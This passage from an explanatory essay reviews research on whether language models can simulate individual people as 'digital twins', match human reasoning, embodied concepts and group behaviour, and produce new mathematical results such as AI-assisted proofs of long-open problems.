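| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record and the 14 demographic facts give statistically indistinguishable accuracy. The full record gives the highest correlation, but at 0.197 it is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The model with no personal information has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. The twins also missed the averages by about a third of a standard deviation, so a whole panel of twins is roughly as useful for estimating an average as asking ten real people.

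Peng and colleagues also describe five systematic distortions in the twins' answers. The most basic is that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the answer of the person it represented, but by only 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal information. Scimex's news release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the twins as performing more like generic personas than like the people they represent.

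The second distortion is stereotyping. Twins given the full record were even closer, at 0.132, to twins given only the demographic facts, which suggests that the other 486 answers had little effect. The third is uneven accuracy across groups. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

The remaining two concern the content of the answers. Twins showed some ideological leanings more strongly than their human counterparts did. They were more inclined to believe that people can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare, and more comfortable with employers using algorithms to choose staff. They were also too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an option makes a similar but clearly better one more popular.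 The twins sometimes did show the human bias when the experiment was famous, probably because the model's training data described it. For example, they showed a strong default effect (a tendency to keep the preselected option) in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version.

Park and colleagues have since tested their own twins for these distortions. Twins given only demographic facts showed the same lack of individuality. They gave the same answer as the actual person on 61% of questions and the same answer as a model without personal information on 75%. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with the model on 64%. The gaps in accuracy by education and income also shrank, but the twins' excessive rationality in the economic games did not.

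### How both results can hold

Suppose three people answer 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their digital twins all answer 3. The twins are off by an average of two thirds of a point, out of a range of four points, so their accuracy with partial credit is 0.83. Yet their answers don't show how the three people differ from one another. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers is undefined because the twins' answers never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such correlations as zero.

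Suppose the twins' answers are 3, 4 and 5 instead. Each is one point too high, so accuracy drops to 0.75. But the answers still rank the three people in the right order, so the correlation is 1. A company that wanted to know which customers to approach first should prefer this second set, despite its lower accuracy.

Something close to this happened in the Columbia data. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The same effect raises the Stanford figure of 0.85, because much of any normalised accuracy comes from answers that most people share.

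The result also depends on how the correlation is calculated. According to Peng and colleagues, the Stanford team originally calculated it across questions for each participant, whereas Peng's team calculated it across participants for each question. Nearly everybody agrees more strongly with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy being cheated", so predictions that simply give the average answer to each question will correlate quite well with one person's answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both correlations for several newer models, and the correlation across questions was consistently higher.

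But differences in scoring can't fully explain the results, since the Stanford twins did distinguish between people. On survey questions with ordered answers, the twins with the fullest records reached a correlation across participants of 0.64. (This estimates the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, and is usually higher than an ordinary correlation.) The more important difference is probably how closely the test questions resemble the record. People naturally mention their marital status when they tell their life story, but not their views on spending on space exploration. In the first Stanford version, twins built with GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.96 on marital status and 0.17 on space spending.

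The German household survey supports this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested twins of 500 people on 183 held-back questions from the survey, which covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, only four points above the Columbia study's under the same partial-credit formula, but their best correlation was 0.590, about three times the Columbia study's. A person's other answers about work and family help a lot in predicting the missing one, but much less in predicting whether that person would share an unfamiliar news article.

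### What limits a twin

The records may not contain what a twin would need. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on each outcome, using the same personal records plus other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no answers to the question, yet they did as well as the conventional model did with about 180 participants. So GPT-4.1 was making reasonable use of the records, and most of what would have distinguished one person from another was apparently not in them. This isn't conclusive, because 650 people is a small sample for learning how 500 answers relate to a new one, and a better method might extract more.

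Adding more material of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked survey questions by how much people's answers varied, and the top three quarters supplied most of the benefit. The relevance of the material matters more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins fill in a personality questionnaire, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographic facts worked much worse. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The study used old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better with the same posts.

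People's inconsistency also lowers the scores, but it explains only part of the shortfall. Park and colleagues estimated that the correlation of 0.64 would have been 0.74 if neither the people nor the twins had varied from one occasion to the next. If inconsistency were the only problem, the corrected figure would be close to 1.

The pull towards the average is harder to judge, because some of it is good forecasting. Someone who knows little about a person should guess near the middle. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, scaling them to minimise squared error makes them vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. But guesses near the middle make a set of twins a bad model of a population, which includes people at the extremes. In the Stanford study, the spread of the demographic twins' answers was 70% of the human spread, and interviews and survey answers raised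 it to 87%. Stretching the predictions to match the human spread makes the crowd more realistic but adds no information about where each person belongs in it. Zhang and Ma found something similar when they used a sample of real answers to correct the twins' average on each question. The averages then matched, but the correlations across people hardly changed.

Excessive rationality is the distortion that most plausibly comes from the language model itself, since richer records did not reduce it. In one classic problem, about 45% of people refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, even though refusing is more dangerous. With five of the models that Zhang and Ma tested, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. Another problem shows people an arbitrary number before asking how many African countries there are. People's guesses shift towards that number, but several models gave the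 correct answer, 54, more than nine times out of ten. The choice of model matters a great deal, since DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human effects and the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7.

Assistant training may make models worse at simulating people, since Binz and colleagues found that base models predict responses in psychology experiments better than assistants do. The evidence is less direct for models of one particular person. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the records and answers of other participants. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5 with the same kind of record. But the fine-tuning also showed the model how other people had answered the same questions, so the gain may have little to do with reversing the effects of assistant training. Fine-tuning also didn't fix the problem in the economic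 games, where the model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone and was too generous instead of too selfish. A cleaner test would give the same personal records to a base model and to the assistant made from it.

Newer models have helped in some respects. Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey, but the two were indistinguishable once Park and colleagues corrected for how much more GPT-4o's answers varied from run to run. Opus was more consistent but didn't clearly capture more about each person. It also exaggerated the effects of experiments more. With interviews, its median effect was 5.2 times the human one, compared with 3.3 times for GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero had the highest correlation of any version (0.232). Twins built on Centaur did worse than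 those built on GPT. The other 2026 studies covered open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. None of this work includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, so it isn't known how well the strongest current models predict individuals.

### Simile's claims

Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. Its clients include the pharmacy chain CVS, and it partners with the polling company Gallup. A client describes a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits real people who fit, collects data about them with their consent, and lets the client question the resulting models. In the Latent Space interview, Joon Sung Park, Simile's chief executive and the lead author of the Stanford study, says that general-purpose models are perhaps 50 to 60% accurate for the general population and sometimes only 20 to 30% for narrower groups. He says Simile's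 approach can bring this up to 85%. The programme's introduction puts the accuracy at 85 to 99% compared with human focus groups.

Park's evidence for the 85% is the Stanford study. That figure is a normalised accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with a raw accuracy of 50 or 60%. In the study's latest version, the same general-purpose model scores 60.4% with demographic facts and 72.8% with interviews and survey answers. These scores become 0.76 and 0.92 when divided by retest agreement. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking people about themselves and needed no special model. The fine-tuned model's 75.2% suggests that training on human answers can improve accuracy further, at least when the training includes the questions the twin will be asked.

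The 85% comes from survey answers, though Park also describes it as covering both attitudes and behaviour. Kinzinger and Hartmann give the Stanford team's normalised figure for the economic games as 0.66, and the interviews did not improve that result. The study also did not test Simile's product. The participants' consent restricts their data to academic research, and the company trains its own models on other data. Those models may well be better than the Stanford twins, but showing this would require a test like Columbia's, with new questions, real customers' answers, and a comparison with simply predicting the average.

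### Playing a persona

Some projects simulate people without trying to copy real individuals. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion personas, about the size of the world's population, created so that developers can test websites and chatbots on simulated users. Each persona is a list of up to 1,290 attributes, such as age, English proficiency and appetite for risk. Software generates most of them from population statistics, using rules to exclude impossible combinations. Other personas are based on sources such as biographies and product reviews, with names removed.

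To check that the agents behave as their personas require, Li and colleagues ran 400 trials on ten kinds of behaviour. In 366 of them (91.5%), the agent showed the behaviour when its persona called for it or held back when the persona did not. The trials compared each agent with a written description rather than a real person's answers, so this figure isn't comparable to the accuracy scores of twins, which have all been lower.

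Suppose 100 shoppers describe themselves as careful with money, but 40 of them would still buy their usual six-pack of soda after a two-dollar price rise. If 100 agents with the persona "careful with money" all refuse to buy it, their adherence score is 100% because they all followed their instructions, but they are wrong about 40 of the shoppers. A company that relied on them would expect to lose all its careful customers, when it would keep 40% of them. Following a persona more strictly can make a simulation less realistic, because people are seldom as consistent as a short description of them.

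Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether the same models could imitate a given personality and infer one from a person's posts. When GPT-4 received a person's actual personality scores, it could fill in a questionnaire to match, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. When the models had only the posts, they often placed people with very high or very low scores near the middle. Li and colleagues recommend using their personas to find problems before a product is released, but say that human studies are still needed before the results are applied to real populations.

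## Reasoning, the body and other people

A teacher who uses a model to find out where a student's reasoning went wrong needs it to reproduce the student's steps as well as the answer. A campaigner looking for an argument that would change somebody's mind needs it to reproduce that person's reasoning too. People also think with their bodies and among other people, while a language model learns mostly from what people have written.

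### Time and tokens

Many recent language models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. People's working is harder to observe, so researchers time their answers or ask them to think aloud.

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' reasoning, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within a type of problem and a correlation of 0.97 across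 types. The higher figure compares only seven averages, so it mostly reflects that arithmetic takes people little time and models few tokens, while grid puzzles take more of both.

Question length could explain a correlation like this, since long questions take people longer to read and might also prompt longer traces. A model could also have learned which forms of logic problem are usually hard, and write more in response to them. To reduce both risks, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used 160 short stories with no formal structure to recognise. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. The 120 participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance.

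After Arthur corrected for problem length, the correlations between the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning traces were positive but modest, from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. This relationship may not be specific to reasoning models. An ordinary model that Arthur asked to think step by step reached 0.20, which was not significantly below the 0.33 of its reasoning counterpart. People and models tended to fail on the same stories. When DeepSeek-R1 chose the right explanation, 82.5% of people's answers were also right, compared with 47.8% when it chose the wrong one. Some of these shared errors may come from stories whose official answer is debatable, since people split almost evenly on the stories the model got wrong.

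People and reasoning models can find the same problems hard but respond to the difficulty differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people who solved a puzzle had spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed, whereas the models' traces were roughly twice as long for wrong answers as for right ones. The direction of the models' result held when Wang compared different models' attempts at the same puzzle. The pattern was similar for intuitive problems but less clear for a set of relational ones. People often give up early on a puzzle they can't do, while a model may continue at length and still get it wrong. A simulation that relied on trace length would therefore be a poor guide to when a person quits.

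### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A model may also settle on an answer in its internal calculations and then write a trace that gives a plausible route to it. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and suspects that the model does its actual reasoning in a form that isn't language. Arthur cites earlier research in which meaningless filler tokens could replace the written steps on some tasks, apparently because any extra text lets the model do more calculation.

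This objection weakens comparisons of content more than comparisons of length. If filler can help, the amount of text may track the amount of work even when the words don't describe that work. Hu and Wang found that two open models wrote more for harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. People are clearly slower when they have to carry a digit in a sum written in numerals, but not clearly slower when the sum is written in words. The larger model's traces showed the same pattern. But text that looks like reasoning isn't enough to produce this match. Hu and Wang describe earlier work in which smaller models learned to imitate the traces of reasoning models. The imitations kept the form, but their correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals.

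People also invent reasons for decisions they have already made. Psychologists try to limit this by having participants speak while they work instead of explaining themselves afterwards. The method fell out of favour because transcribing and labelling the recordings was so laborious, but software now does much of that work. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues recorded 640 people playing an arithmetic game. There is evidence that such speech contains real information about how people choose. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), an automated search for models of human choice found models that predicted better and had a different structure when it could use think-aloud records as well as the choices.

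In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, the largest comparison of content, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or breaking a problem into parts, in 1,346 of people's think-aloud records and in models' traces on the same 30 problems. The models' traces contained every element that people used. People and models differed most when their reasoning failed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of people's reasoning was 0.79 points lower when their answer was wrong, compared with a drop of only 0.18 for models. When they were going wrong, people sometimes remarked that they weren't good at this sort of problem, while models kept writing coherent text and checked their steps less.

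One of the problems was about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant attributed this to a mismatch in communication styles and added that it hurt because prompt replies were important to them. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, reached the same conclusion in more than twice as many words, but wrote as an outsider about the situation "the user described". Some of the differences may come from the method, since people thinking aloud leave familiar steps unsaid.

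Those models were solving the problems rather than imitating people. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) instead asked GPT-4.1 to continue the spoken thoughts of ten students working on chemistry problems. After a student had said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote that it would lay things out step by step, then worked through the whole solution. It also predicted that the students would get 69% of their next steps right, when they got about 36%. With more context (the full problem and the tutor's feedback), its prediction rose to 83%. Peng and colleagues found the same excessive competence in their digital twins. Borchers and colleagues used minimal prompts, though, and expect that fine-tuning on real think-aloud records would help.

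Language models can reproduce some of the errors and inconsistencies in human reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models simple questions about everyday events. If the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup still gets colder, but people and models often got this wrong. Both also reasoned better about a distant city to someone's north than about a painting to their north, although the geometry is identical. People were right 71% of the time, and the model whose answers best matched theirs, a mid-sized Gemma model, was right 61% of the time. GPT-5.2 (87%) and DeepSeek-R1 (90%) were more accurate, but their answers matched people's less closely.

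Studdiford and Lupyan then disturbed individual neurons inside the models. The resemblance to people depended mainly on neurons that respond to specific content, such as what is to the north, and less on neurons that track the abstract structure of the problem. They conclude that people, too, rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They may be right, but nobody can run the same test on a person, and two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. The resemblance also has exceptions. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports that most models follow rules more strictly than people do when judging causes, because people seem to allow for causes that the question doesn't mention.

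### What the embodied view claims

Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that text alone could teach a model to think as people do. In their view, human thought depends on the body, both when people learn concepts and when they use them to think.

*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes a research programme that began in opposition to the idea that concepts are abstract symbols, like words in an inner language. On the grounded view, concepts get their meaning from the senses and from movement. A child would therefore learn the concept of a flower by seeing, touching and smelling flowers, and somebody who had only read about them would have a poorer concept.

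The claim about thinking as it happens is often called embodied simulation, which *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* describes as the activation of sensory, motor and emotional states that match what a person is hearing or reading about. Someone who understands a sentence about kicking a ball would partly be rehearsing a kick. Wider versions of the claim include the body's current situation, such as which way the head is turned.

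If the body matters only for learning, an AI without one might make up for it with better data, such as images, recordings of movement or people's own descriptions. If the body also takes part in thinking as it happens, a model would need something that does the same job while it runs. A brain copied into software might need a simulated body for this reason. A friend choosing between two jobs may choose differently because she is exhausted after a sleepless night, and a model of her can't take that into account unless it somehow receives the information.

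Neither claim rules out language models in advance. People who are blind from birth can reason about colours much as sighted people do, so they must learn from language some of what others learn by sight. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes settling the matter by testing whether models are bad at explaining human behaviour for the concepts where bodily experience should matter most.

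### Rating a flower by smell

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing ratings by several thousand people. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the people. Some questions did not mention the body directly, such as how exciting a flower is or how easy it is to imagine. Others asked how much people experience a flower through each of six senses, or through actions of the hands, legs, torso, mouth or head.

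For each kind of rating, Xu and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings correlated with those of individual people, and compared this with how well people's ratings correlated with one another. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Type of rating | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
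| Not directly about the body (emotion, size, imageability and so on) | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| The senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Agreement was weakest for movement. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers accounted for each word's concreteness, so it wasn't simply due to the models having trouble with concrete words.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues found that the newer models had improved most on the ratings most closely tied to vision, including how easy a thing is to imagine and how it feels to the touch. Across the 18 kinds of rating, the strength of the link with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. This is consistent with the idea that learning from images helps, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5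 in other ways. Training the same model with and without images would be a cleaner test.

*Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* reports that models newer than those four follow human ratings more closely, though still less well for senses and movement than for other qualities of words. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, fine-tuning a model on a portion of the human ratings can substantially improve its sensory and motor ratings. A few thousand ratings can't give a model the experience of smelling a rose, so much of the relevant information was probably already in the text it was trained on.

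*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that high ratings settle the issue. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on two tasks. In the first, models rated nouns on 14 qualities, such as taste, emotion and movement. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, where the estimated maximum was 0.87, and larger models did better. In the second, models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the replies into types (senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, or associations with other words) and checked whether each word drew the same types of reply from people and models. The best correlation was 0.38, against a maximum of about 0.97, and larger models did no better.

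The models produced too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. They resembled one another far more than they resembled people. A second experiment with different words gave almost the same result (0.37 against 0.92), and neither different prompts nor training on images closed the gap. Base models did moderately better than assistants, which fits the earlier evidence that assistant training makes models less like people.

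The models in this study could therefore describe a good deal about how people experience things when asked, but didn't draw on that information unprompted as people do. More data about smells and movements might not fix that. We would expect this result if the claim about thinking as it happens were true, but the experiment can't show that the lack of a body caused it. A model trained on many human examples of listing properties might do much better, even without a body.

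The case for learning concepts from language alone is stronger with ordinary objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave a model descriptions of thousands of object concepts, had it work out the word for each, and concluded that predicting text can by itself produce human-like concepts. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take the middle position that people learn some concepts from seeing and grasping things and others from patterns of words. They add that comparing models with different inputs can help separate the two.

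### Simulated groups

Individual answers don't always show how people will behave in a group. People defer to a confident speaker, follow friends or become more stubborn when someone annoys them. To simulate these effects, researchers give several copies of a language model different roles and let them interact.

The best check is to match each simulated group to a real one. Researchers did this with Lost at Sea, an exercise from social psychology. They randomly assigned 748 people to groups that elected a leader. In some groups, members could see details such as each other's names and genders, while in others they saw only aliases. The researchers then used the data from these groups to set up matching groups of Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemma 3 agents. Some models reproduced people's biases, while others masked them and tried to compensate.

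An agent that compensates for bias may advise a real committee better, but it predicts less accurately whom the committee will elect. The results also depended on the context and on which cues the agents received, so a model that passes in one kind of election could fail in another.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, think there is a more fundamental problem than bias. They imagine a town meeting in which AI agents play rural residents, coastal residents, planners and low-income renters, and discuss compulsory flood insurance. The agents all end up supporting one subsidy plan, citing "equity" and "resilience", and none mentions losing a home or income from land. Their agreement may only reflect the model's tendency to give moderate, acceptable answers, even though it looks like the result of a discussion.

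They propose instead giving each agent an explicit map of beliefs and how they support one another. Suppose a renter opposes new flats because she expects her rent to rise. If the council then guarantees her rent, her opposition should weaken, but a neighbour who objects to the noise should remain just as opposed. An agent without such a map may just rephrase its old position. The maps would also be reusable. If a model already has someone's views on housing density and public transport, it has much of what it needs to predict her view of flats beside a railway station.

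Li, Wu and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that people hold contradictory beliefs, so a consistent map of beliefs might be less realistic than a chatbot that contradicts itself. They answer that agents needn't be consistent, but that their contradictions should have causes, as people's do. The second is that people often make up their reasons afterwards. They answer that even a made-up human reason draws on the person's memories, values and beliefs about causes, while a language model can produce one without drawing on any of these.

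The second answer is only partly convincing. A language model's reasons do have causes inside the model, even if those causes are not the beliefs of the person it is playing. If a renter's stated reason had little to do with her opposition, a belief map built from her interview would reproduce the mistake. The proposal needs a direct test. Researchers could change one consideration for a real group and its simulated counterpart, then see whether the same people change their minds in both. Belief maps are a promising design, but they should not be considered an improvement in prediction until they pass such a test.

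### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that projects like these can never succeed completely. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they describe human intelligence as a capacity of mind and body working as a single system, which language and social life continually shape. They argue that this system is complex in a technical sense, and that no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour. Because computers can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer could emulate human intelligence and no machine could equal it.

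They use "complex system" to mean a system whose parts and interactions keep changing, so that its past isn't a representative sample of its future. Such a system takes in energy from outside, and its behaviour depends on context and can be chaotic. The planets, by contrast, follow the same law of gravity from one century to the next. In a conversation, "fine" can mean agreement or resentment, or that a marriage is over, depending on what the two people have said to each other over the years, and the reply creates a situation that has never existed before.

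Few people would deny that minds and societies are complex in this way. The claim about mathematics is more doubtful, because "a mathematical model" can mean two things. It can mean equations derived from a theory of how the system works, and nobody has such equations for a mind. But it can also mean any calculation whose results match the system's behaviour closely enough, which is what a learned model is. Centaur, for example, predicted people's choices better than psychologists' models did, without starting from a theory of how people choose. Similarly, a child can learn to tell when her father is about to lose his temper without knowing about adrenaline.

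Landgrebe and Smith reply that a neural network is still a function fitted to examples, and it works only where new cases resemble the old ones. If people and societies keep changing, no collection of examples is ever representative. For instance, a model trained only on records from before 2007 would have no examples of how people behave when they carry an iPhone.

Unfamiliar situations are a serious problem for these models, though people also face them without examples, as the parents of the first teenagers with smartphones did. Both the Centaur-style models and the Columbia twins struggled with unfamiliar material but did not fail altogether, and GPT-4 predicted the effects in unpublished experiments well. New situations usually share something with old ones, and developers can retrain a model as new records come in.

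People predict and understand one another reasonably well after growing up with a small, unrepresentative sample of humanity, and they do it without solving equations. Landgrebe and Smith's argument risks implying that they can't. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a person is not a computer, but then they also need to show that brains do something relevant that no computation can approximate. The complexity of brains doesn't establish this, because a complex process can still have regularities that a computer can learn.

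Even if nobody can ever emulate a mind, a machine might still equal one, because equal ability doesn't require the same inner workings. Li, Kargupta and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down as an example of what language models can now do. That proof did not require a model of any particular mathematician. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger against a simulation meant to follow one person for years, through friendships, illnesses and social changes that its training data could not have included.

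## Producing new ideas

Suppose a council asks what to do with a disused railway station. A language model might suggest a better use than any resident would think of. It might instead suggest flats, cafés and car parks in the same proportions as 500 residents would. Or it might predict that Ruth, who runs the bakery opposite, will propose a covered market.

These are three separate abilities, though all of them could be called creativity. The first requires only an equally good outcome, the second requires typical outcomes in the right proportions, and predicting Ruth requires the same outcome she would reach. A model could find the best use for the station and still be very bad at guessing what anyone in the town would say.

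### Theories that go beyond the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg doubt that language models can produce new knowledge, except by fluke. In their view, a model learns which words tend to occur together in past writing, and its answers reword what people have already said. It can't check a claim against the world, so its answers follow the most common view in its training text. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. If somebody asked it about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would reject the claim and call Galileo deluded, because many centuries of books had put the Earth at the centre.

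In "Theory Is All You Need," Felin and Holweg argue that people can believe more than their evidence supports, a "data-belief asymmetry" they consider essential to new knowledge. Their main example is powered flight around 1900, when anyone who matched their beliefs to the evidence would have given up. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and that the largest ones struggle to take off. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The German flight pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in an attempt in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The New York Times estimated that success would take between one and ten million years.

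The Wrights instead broke flight down into lift, propulsion and steering. They used this theory of what flight required to decide which data to look for and which experiments to run. LeConte had plenty of data, but it was about weight, which turned out not to determine whether a machine can fly.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked this example with hindsight. Many beliefs that go against the evidence are wrong, so stubbornness alone can't explain new knowledge. Their more persuasive point is that people can use a theory about causes to decide what to test next. They also limit their argument to AI at the time of writing, when the newest models dated from early 2024, and allow that later systems might reason as people do.

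### How AI solved open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the argument because computers can check proofs and mathematicians know which problems are unsolved. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had believed for decades. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician had suggested the problem, and several others have since verified the result. Quanta Magazine reports a similar case, in which AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

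Both results are hard to reconcile with the Galileo example. The prevailing view was that the conjecture was true and that the object did not exist. Instead of repeating that view, these systems produced the opposite answers, which held up.

The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows in more detail how the work was divided. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company put a new internal model to work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The company ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group.

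OpenAI's staff gave some groups the versions of the problem in which the flow always stays smooth, and other groups the versions in which it breaks down. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful findings with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. They had sent 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

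The general strategy seems to have come from people. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a method that few others used. They built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution to the equations, and combined them into a solution in which the speed becomes infinite. But the outside force needed to drive the combined flow became irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. The AI appears to have found a way to keep it smooth.

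Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using a method similar to that of OpenAI's agents, with help from several AI models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it solved the Euler problem by completely different means.

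People had a smaller part in another result, on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the important ones lie on a single line. By August 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches. Scientific American reports that the people in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going".

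In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge had worked out how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and led Claude to the corresponding construction for the real problem. Claude then went well beyond what Alpöge could follow in detail. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records four separate computer checks, none of which found an error.

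The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that nobody can learn much from one they can't understand. Their objection concerns the proof's value to mathematicians, and the result is still new. But a new result may not contain a new idea. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing kinds. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Rubinstein has begun a readable account, whose second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions.

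Felin and Holweg's claim that language models can't produce new knowledge is therefore wrong, at least for mathematics. The Navier–Stokes work also suggests that a large enough search can succeed without the kind of belief they consider essential. The Wrights had to commit to the idea that flight was possible because they had only one working life each, whereas OpenAI could pursue both answers at once and see which led to a proof.

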